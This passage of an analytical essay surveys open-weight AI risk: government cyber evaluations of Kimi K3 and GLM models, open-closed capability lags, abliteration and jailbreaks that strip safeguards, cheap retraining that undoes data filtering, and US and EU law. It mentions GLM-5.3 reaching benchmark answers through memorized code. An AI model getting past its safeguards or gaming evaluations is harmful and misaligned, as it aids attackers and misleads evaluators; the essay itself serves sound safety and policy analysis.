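CAISI left the trained refusals in place on every model and tested no abliterated copies. It therefore described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference to the exploit development results, since the model was already cooperating. It matters more in biology, where GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the US ones. CAISI scored those answers for compliance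 and detail, but not for correctness.

### Two messages from one assessment

AISI summed up the Kimi test in one line on its blog, saying that K3 trails the leading closed US models on cyber capability. By contrast, the news site Forkast reported that the model's safeguards had failed, under a headline announcing that the weights would "drop today" (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*). Park (2026) had already written in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* that K3 had no safeguards against offensive use.

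The agencies' findings support both messages. K3 was much less capable than the best US models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Park claimed more than the evidence supports, because a model can refuse openly malicious requests and still help with exploits, as GLM-5.2 did. Mindgard also needed a jailbreak to get K3 to ignore its safeguards on weapons.

The American lead makes K3's weights matter less only if attackers can get past the closed models' safeguards. If they can't, the lead protects people from K3 only through defenders' use of the better models.

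An earlier CAISI evaluation, of DeepSeek's models, had produced a similar split. In October 2025, Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reaction to it: "American AI dominates". CAISI also warned in the evaluation that growing use of the models could put US national security at risk.

How far K3 trails American models depends on which ones it is compared with. In CAISI's assessment two weeks before the Kimi results, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, again with system safeguards off. K3 scored only six to nine points lower than these two publicly released models. The comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% in the first assessment to 24.4% in the second, which suggests that the testing had changed.

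Neither headline mentioned the assessment's comparison of K3 with GLM-5.2, which is the most useful one for a decision about K3's weights because anyone could already download GLM-5.2. K3 scored eight points higher on ExploitBench and got six steps further into the network, though neither model achieved arbitrary code execution. Releasing K3 would therefore have given attackers with the hardware to run its 2.8 trillion parameters a somewhat better tool, particularly against weakly defended networks.

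AISI had said it would test K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were public. As of November 25, its blog listed no results from such a test.

### How many months open models trail

Testers often measure the gap between open and closed models by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

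AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to some that usually need a decade of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusted the network result less because it came from fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

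DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't a leader in cybersecurity even then. This suggests a longer lag than the headline range of four to seven months, which better describes the best open model than open models in general.

Other testers reached different estimates, sometimes for the same model. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how far behind GLM-5.3, the August 2026 successor to GLM-5.2, was. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI's parent agency estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind.

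| Open-weight model | Tester | What the tests covered | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields combined | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
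| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's parent agency | Cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI warned that its results apply only to cybersecurity abilities. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 support this warning, because the model's lag was about two months shorter in cybersecurity than overall. Neither lag is a basis for estimating how far open models trail in biology, where the tests, training data and obstacles for an attacker are all different.

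AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it hadn't tried to tune its set-up to get their best performance. An attacker with the weights can spend as long as they like doing that. They can also train the model further, which AISI didn't attempt and which may matter much more.

### What a lag says about marginal risk

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. If the best closed models can find and exploit a kind of flaw today, and open models will be able to in four months, defenders with access to the closed models have four months to fix as many of those flaws as they can. How much harm follows depends on what they do in that time. A simple calculation shows this:

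Flaws left = flaws the new model can exploit − flaws fixed per month × lag in months

Suppose a new closed model can exploit 1,000 flaws in widely used software that older models couldn't. If defenders fix 150 a month, 400 are left after four months and none after seven. If they fix only 50 a month, 800 are left after four months and 650 after seven. The three extra months therefore help fast defenders much more than slow ones.

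Defenders have used at least some of this time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found, and the fix protects only the people who install it. ExploitBench tests the ability to attack systems without the fix.

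Even an exact count of the remaining flaws wouldn't determine the marginal risk, which also depends on the attackers and their alternatives. A release with a four-month lag could cause enormous harm or none.

A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean that open models are catching up in ability. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, concluded from AISI's figures that the gap between the models companies can control and those anyone can download is shrinking. The gap does appear to be shrinking when measured in months, though the estimate for 2026 comes from only two models. But AISI has also found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete is doubling faster than before. As an invented example, if that length doubled every eight months in 2025, a lag of eight months meant that closed models could handle tasks twice as long as open models could. If it now doubles every four months,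 a lag of five and a half months means tasks 2.6 times as long. Defenders could therefore have less time and a bigger lead at once.

A lag measured in months doesn't account for price, which could affect how many attempts an attacker makes. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help only with tasks that the cheaper model can sometimes do, but that may be enough for mass attacks on poorly defended targets.

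### GLM-5.3 and what has happened since

K3 was the best open-weight model for hacking for about a month. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which makes it about a ninth of K3's size, so more people can run it. Any risk that K3's release added over existing open models was therefore mostly short-lived, since attackers soon had a better and smaller model.

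GLM-5.3 also shows how much the test of GLM-5.2 may have missed about what further training could add. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the two models share the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training a developer does after a model has learned from its main body of text. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, without independent verification, compared with the 21% to 24% that CAISI and AISI had measured for GLM-5.2. OpenAI's security training had barely improved gpt-oss, but that result evidently doesn't hold for every model, though few attackers could match Z.ai's resources.

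When AISI published its estimate of the lag, it cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with a leading model from April. It was probably still far behind those of July, since the leading US models in the Kimi assessment had achieved arbitrary code execution on about half the flaws.

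Anthropic also tested the safeguards that the agencies had left switched off. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The Kimi assessment lacked a comparison like this. But Anthropic was testing a competitor's model against its own, and techniques that work against one model may be the wrong ones for another. In February, AISI had described an automated method that produces jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. Anthropic's researchers also abliterated GLM-5.3 and found that it could still do most of its normal work.

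The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a different test. Irregular also found that memorized training data affects many such scores. When it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had memorized played a part in about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

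A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by spotting what has changed, but it can't do this with a flaw that was always there. Its score may therefore overstate how well it would find new flaws in real software. Irregular had seen closed models use memory this way too, so the lag between open and closed models may be more reliable than either group's scores. ExploitBench gives every model the patch, which should make memory less of an advantage.

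The Decoder has suggested that safeguards on closed models may also limit the hacking ability of open models. US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that is true, Anthropic's filters would have kept most advanced hacking out of the training material, which could explain why K3 did better on general tests than on exploits. This explanation is speculative, and Z.ai's progress a month later suggests that any such obstacle didn't delay other developers for long.

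The lag could now grow for a different reason, which is that some Chinese developers are limiting what they release. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Moonshot and Tencent had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, and that Alibaba had released its newest Qwen model without weights. If other developers do the same, defenders will have more time before anyone can download a model with the abilities of today's best closed models. GLM-5.3 would then remain one of the best open models for attackers for longer, and its release would have added more to the risk than it seemed to in August.

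Attackers are already using open models. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Investigators who still have the attackers' tools and logs could check which steps the model carried out and whether an older model could have done them.

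## Models trained without dangerous knowledge, and what a failed attack shows

Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of their newest open models. A developer can also try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing the relevant text from its training data. Anyone who then stripped out the model's refusals would get a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to help with them.

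Testers check whether such ignorance lasts by trying to train the knowledge back in. One successful attack proves that the safeguard can fail, however many others didn't work. If every attack fails, the testers have shown only that the safeguard withstood the effort they made. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to find a workable attack if there was one:

chance that a workable attack exists after a failed test = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

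Here *p* is the chance we gave, before the test, that a workable attack exists, and *d* is the chance that the testers would have found one if it did. If *p* is 50%, a failed attack lowers the chance to 44% when *d* is 20%, and to 9% when *d* is 90%. Nobody knows *d* exactly, but testers can get some idea of it by running the same attack on a model they know to be vulnerable.

### Filtering out biological threats

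O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with text related to biological threats. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They first listed terms typical of such text and searched every training document for them. About 91% of the documents contained too few of the terms to raise suspicion, so they stayed in the training data.

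The team built two versions of the filter. The stricter one removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the main training data. The milder one worked the same way for most of training, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, a program that checked whether each one was really about the unwanted subject. About half of them were kept. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

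The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on all of it. These models are small; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and colleagues also used.

A model can score well above chance on that test without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The smallest Qwen model in Dombrowski and colleagues' study scored 51%, so it may have known almost none of the biology being tested. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the other options, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

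The team found no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology. They warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. A better classifier would reduce that risk, since the stricter filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them further on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, in about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after the original training. One of those defences was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

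The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the team trained them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to restore missing knowledge, although it can accidentally remove refusals.

Defences added after training have a poor record. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that people can reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. The knowledge was apparently still in the model. By comparison, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 150,000 passages, counting repeats. The two figures come from different models and tests, so their ratio doesn't precisely measure how much better filtering is.

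The attack's success against circuit breaking shows that it could uncover knowledge a model already had, but not that it was good at teaching a model something new, as an attack on a filtered model must. A better check would be to filter out a harmless subject as well and see how quickly the same kind of training restores it.

Failed attacks also call for caution when a defence's own developers ran them. Casper and colleagues observe that developers of defences added after training often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Even careful developers may be worse at imagining how to break a defence they have spent months on than someone new to it. *Deep Ignorance* is also a test by a defence's own developers, who say that other attacks could probably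 get more out of their models.

The attack already tried is cheap, even if nobody finds a better one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to train a model for 100 steps could easily continue for thousands more. They think good training text may be the real obstacle, because the WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous material could be even harder to assemble, though nobody knows how good it would have to be.

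### Answers without knowledge

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of small models, then trained the models to chat. The models still answered health questions. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and others gave fluent answers that were also false. A language model acting as judge rated the answers at least ten times lower for correctness than those of an unfiltered model, but only three or four times lower for coherence.

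If someone abliterated a model trained without dangerous knowledge and showed it to lawmakers, it might answer every request, and they would see a 100% success rate. The answers would be worthless, but the fluent ones would look much like a dangerous model's. Whoever runs a demonstration therefore has to check the content of the answers as well as whether the model complied, as Georgetown's Stef Batalis did for NBC News.

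*Deep Ignorance* included the experiment that Casper and colleagues cited, in which a model answered from a text it was given. The experiment used 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked when the team both trained a model further and gave it the text.

How much this weakness matters depends on where the missing information is. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find it with a search tool, the user could have searched too, so the model probably adds little. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than novices, and suspect the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model would be worse than an unfiltered one at choosing what to look up and at noticing a bad source. They know of no test of this in large models. GAO's investigators got usable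 plans from chatbots that mostly combined public information, so filtering may achieve very little against attacks of that kind.

Filtering also seems unsuited to preventing some harmful behaviour. Earlier attempts to make models safer by removing toxic text had mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can develop from almost any text. A filtered model might therefore still tell a user to go ahead with an attack, as one of NCITE's models did, even if it couldn't give useful instructions for carrying it out.

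### Larger models and dual-use fields

Evidence from 2026 suggests that filtering removes more ability from larger models, but the findings conflict on how hard that ability is to restore. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. With the second method, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

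*Deep Ignorance* found that removing whole documents from the training data gave a more than tenfold advantage over defences applied later. When Rathi and Radford trained medical knowledge back into their models, however, the model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much text as one that had gone through unlearning. The model with words and phrases removed needed roughly 13 times as much.

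Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering weaker still. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles. They then added suppression, which periodically makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text during training. This raised the requirement about 20 times, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

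Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that process protein sequences instead of language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models and barely changed their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences recovered nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80. Most of those sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't face the shortage of training text that O'Brien and colleagues partly rely on.

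| Study | Largest model | What the filter removed | Test of recovery | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological threats | Answering questions | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | Medical text | Predicting medical articles | Recovered after 0.1 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medical text | Predicting medical articles | Recovered after 2.1 million |
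| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins | Recovered within 1.4 billion |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably in part because they use different tests. A model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical articles long before it learns many medical facts, and learning either makes the next word easier to predict. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, became markedly better at predicting viral sequences within 100 steps of training on virus data, but its score on a test of hazardous knowledge barely rose. Answering questions is closer to what an attacker needs than predicting text, so the *Deep Ignorance* result is more relevant to misuse, although its models only picked answers and never had to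 write a working procedure.

The same study found that Evo 2 seemed to contain some hazardous knowledge even though its developers had filtered the training data. The model may have generalized from related material that the filter left in. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so we can't tell how much the filtering reduced that knowledge.

Undoing a filter seems to cost more in larger models. In the protein models, the cost rose three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, roughly in line with the increase in size. If that continued, restoring the knowledge in a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $8,000. This is a long extrapolation from one kind of model, but $8,000 is far below the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend on gpt-oss.

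It is less clear whether filtering can work in dual-use fields. Removing medicine from Glarou and Jaggi's largest model also made it worse at biology questions. The drop was about a third as large as the drop on medical questions, and the model lost almost nothing on general subjects. Hacking and computer security overlap much more than medicine and biology do, since both depend on finding flaws in code. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have a commercial reason to keep their models good at coding. None of the studies in the table removed hacking knowledge, so they can't show whether a developer could do it without ruining the model for programmers.

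Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics. They cite OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss as an ineffective example. Developers rarely say how much text they removed, so it is hard to find out why one filter works and another doesn't.

### How hard a test has to try

Researchers have not agreed on how long an attack must fail before a safeguard counts as resistant. *TamperBench* (2026) finds that studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success. To address this, it runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. This makes the results comparable, but a developer could build a safeguard that resists only those nine attacks.

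Tse and colleagues want developers to consider everything a later user could do to the weights, including merging the model with another, compressing it, or using its answers to train a new one. A safeguard that holds against eight of these methods but fails against the ninth gives little protection, because an attacker needs only one that works. Averaging results across attacks can mislead for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues plotted the average of four training attacks, but an attacker would use the most effective one.

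The length of a test should depend on the attacker it is meant to represent. A model that withstands $50 worth of training has passed a reasonable test against a hobbyist, but this is almost no evidence that it would withstand a group with millions of dollars. Training steps and tokens are poor measures of an attacker's effort, because a step costs far more on a large model than on a small one. Money, working time and the difficulty of getting the data would be more useful measures.

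Testers can avoid much of the problem by continuing until the attack succeeds and then reporting what it cost. Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi, and Maiwald and colleagues all did a version of this. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that broke each model fastest, so that a poorly chosen attack wouldn't make a defence look strong. The result is only an upper limit on the cost, since somebody may find a cheaper method. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of training and say that cheaper attacks may well exist. But knowing that an attack costs at most $80 is more informative than knowing that the model resisted 10,000 steps.

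Filtering a model's training data makes little difference, even if it is hard to undo, while attackers can download an unfiltered model of similar ability. It would matter more if the new model were much more capable than any unfiltered one, or if every leading developer filtered its data, because attackers would then have to restore the missing knowledge themselves or use an older model.

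## How laws and policy disputes use the evidence

Lawmakers who define a dangerous model have to decide what to compare it with. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill excluded harm from information that was otherwise "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

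SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, mostly requires developers to disclose risks and doesn't forbid risky releases. The law's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, for example. The definition excludes information that is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, which is a broadly trained AI model that people can adapt to many tasks.

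### What counts as available elsewhere

Under SB 1047, a developer's liability for harm from information its model provided depended partly on whether an ordinary person could have found that information elsewhere. A commenter on the forum post *my takes on sb 1047* pointed out that a developer could therefore be liable for harm from public information, perhaps a method in a specialist journal, if an ordinary person couldn't reasonably have found it. The bill didn't say whether the person also had to be able to understand the information, which is harder for a novice than finding it.

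SB 53 drops the ordinary-person standard, and its exclusion depends instead on whether the information is already public in a "substantially similar" form. This could matter in cases like GAO's test, where the chatbots put together information that wasn't new. Twenty facts in twenty papers are not obviously "substantially similar" to one plan that puts them in order, so the exclusion might not cover the plan, though a court could read the phrase differently.

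The two texts also differ on comparisons with other AI models. Under SB 53, a developer can't defend its model by pointing out that existing open-weight models give the same answer, because only sources other than foundation models count. SB 1047 ruled out comparisons only with "covered" models and their derivatives. Covered models were those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Read literally, the bill would have let a developer point to a model that cost less to train and had its refusals removed.

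SB 53 uses a pre-AI baseline, which keeps small additions from being overlooked one at a time but doesn't show what one more release adds. That seems acceptable in a disclosure law, but it would be a poor basis for blocking a particular release. The baseline also has a gap, because a website that reproduces a chatbot's answer is arguably a public source other than a foundation model.

SB 53's exclusion covers only information. Its definition includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who gets a model to write an exploit and then launches the attack personally may fall outside the definition, however good the exploit is.

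### Safeguards and altered copies

Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a model could count as a dangerous "dual-use" model if it substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NTIA explained that models qualified "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against such use. How often a model refuses harmful requests is therefore irrelevant to whether it qualifies, which suits open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards. The definition doesn't specify a baseline for judging whether a model lowers the barrier.

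President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His 2026 Executive Order 14409 creates a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the new order aims to expand voluntary national security oversight of these models without requiring a licence or clearance before release.

SB 1047 would have gone further on altered copies. Developers would have had to describe how their tests assessed changes made after training, including fine-tuning, added tools and the removal of safeguards. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss was a test of this kind. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but only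 the copies they controlled, so developers who published weights could have complied.

SB 53 does not specifically require developers to test altered copies of their models. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million deploys a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, while a smaller developer has to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Many open-weight models come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

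In the European Union, an open licence does not exempt a general-purpose model with systemic risk from the main safety duties. As Tse and colleagues summarise the rules, its provider must evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Abliteration is hard to classify under this test because it barely changes what a model can do but may greatly change the risk. Even if abliterating a model makes someone a provider, regulators would struggle to enforce these duties against an anonymous account that posts an abliterated copy.

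### Applying the exclusion to a transcript

Suppose that a researcher abliterates a newly published model, gets a 20-step answer about making a pathogen, and sends the transcript to California's authorities. A biologist confirms that all 20 steps are correct. Other specialists find 17 of them spread over 12 published papers, but can't find the remaining three. To show that the model posed a catastrophic risk under SB 53, the state would need evidence on several points:

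| What the state would have to show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The answer is expert-level assistance | Grading by specialists who don't know where the text came from |
| Nothing substantially similar is public outside AI models | A documented search by people who know the field |
| The model would contribute materially to mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | Uplift studies, and an estimate of who would attempt an attack |
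| The risk was foreseeable | The developer's own tests and what others knew at the time |

Evaluators can grade the transcript's text to address the first point and search for that text to address the second. The transcript provides no evidence of how many people could carry out the steps.

The search is harder for the state than for the developer, because one textbook with all 20 steps would settle the matter in the developer's favour, whereas the specialists' failure to find three steps may only mean that they missed a paper. Which steps are missing also matters more than how many. The published papers are nearly as useful as the answer if any competent student could fill in the three steps, but if attackers usually fail at those steps, the model may have supplied the only part that mattered.

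SB 53 doesn't prohibit publishing a model, even one that clearly poses a catastrophic risk. To prove a breach, the state would have to show that the developer had failed in some duty, for example by making a materially false or misleading statement about the risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer that had run a competent test and honestly reported no danger would therefore probably not be in breach, even if the transcript later showed that the report was wrong.

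Under SB 1047, the same transcript would have led to a different argument. The state could have said that no ordinary person would find and combine 12 technical papers. The developer could have replied that a cheaper open-weight model already provided the 17 published steps. The dispute would then have been about the other three steps.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models set off a public dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, had signed an open letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2, including OpenAI but not Anthropic.

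Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But its signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and that outside researchers can find a model's flaws and develop safeguards if they can examine it. Their main evidence is the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and they cite no test or study.

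The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. Developers can publish a fix for a flaw in a program, and users have good reason to install it. But releasing a model whose refusals are harder to remove doesn't help much, because an attacker can keep the old version. The comparison works better for flaws that harm the model's own users, since they have a reason to switch.

The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but nobody could recall an open-weight model after it caused the harm that justified a restriction. The signatories have a stronger case when they say that closed models aren't inherently safe, a claim that GAO's test later supported.

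In his reply, which Anthropic published three days after the letter, Dario Amodei rejects a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, whether or not it publishes them. His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, which he thinks open weights from any country may make more likely. He argues, it seems rightly, that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about such misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

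Amodei asks instead for export controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of American models' abilities through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He disputes the signatories' view that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case, for which his example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. He wants such questions "empirically answered by rigorous pre-release testing, not assumed in advance".

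Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei mentions the accusation that the company wants to protect its business. Most of the letter's signatories also have commercial interests, since many sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models. These interests are a good reason to want the tests that both sides say they support, but they don't show that either side's argument is wrong.

Those tests could answer only part of Amodei's question. A developer can measure how much a copy of its model with the safeguards removed helps an attacker, but not how quickly hospitals and water companies will use the model to fix their own systems. Evidence on defence must come largely from observing what happens after similar releases. In biology, uplift trials so far have also been too small to be conclusive.

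The two sides therefore disagree more sharply about what to do when a test is inconclusive. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions", which suggests that they would allow the release. Amodei doesn't say what he would do. A law that required testing without settling this question would set no consequence for an inconclusive result, which is the most common one.

He says testing would have to be global to be effective, which means persuading China to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it would also serve China's interests. A testing requirement that covered only American developers would have missed Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which by September was the best open-weight model for hacking.

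### The House report on Chinese models

The two House committees that had been investigating Chinese models since April published their report on November 20. The announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Most of the report's five findings concern adoption, price, copying from American models and Chinese strategy, and only the last is mainly about the models' risks.

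The evidence on adoption is the strongest. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60% of American requests, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, gave the committees documents and briefings about their use of Chinese models. Heavy use doesn't establish dependence, because a company that can switch models in a week depends on its supplier much less than one that has built a product on the weights, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5.

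The committees warn that Chinese models may put users' security at risk by behaving differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system may have problems that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution with American models too.

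Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites more specific evidence. CAISI found that Chinese models are more susceptible to hidden instructions in the material they read. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on subjects politically sensitive in China. Researchers can find such problems by testing the model as an ordinary company would use it, with its refusals in place.

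The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner present the evidence on misuse in the chairmen's foreword. They cite GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits and say that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip its safeguards. They also describe breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

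The South Korean case is better evidence of harm than any demonstration, because the attacks happened. To learn what open weights added, investigators would need to know whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy or used DeepSeek's own service, and whether another model would have worked as well.

These concerns call for different evidence, and a harmful answer from a stripped model is relevant to only one of them:

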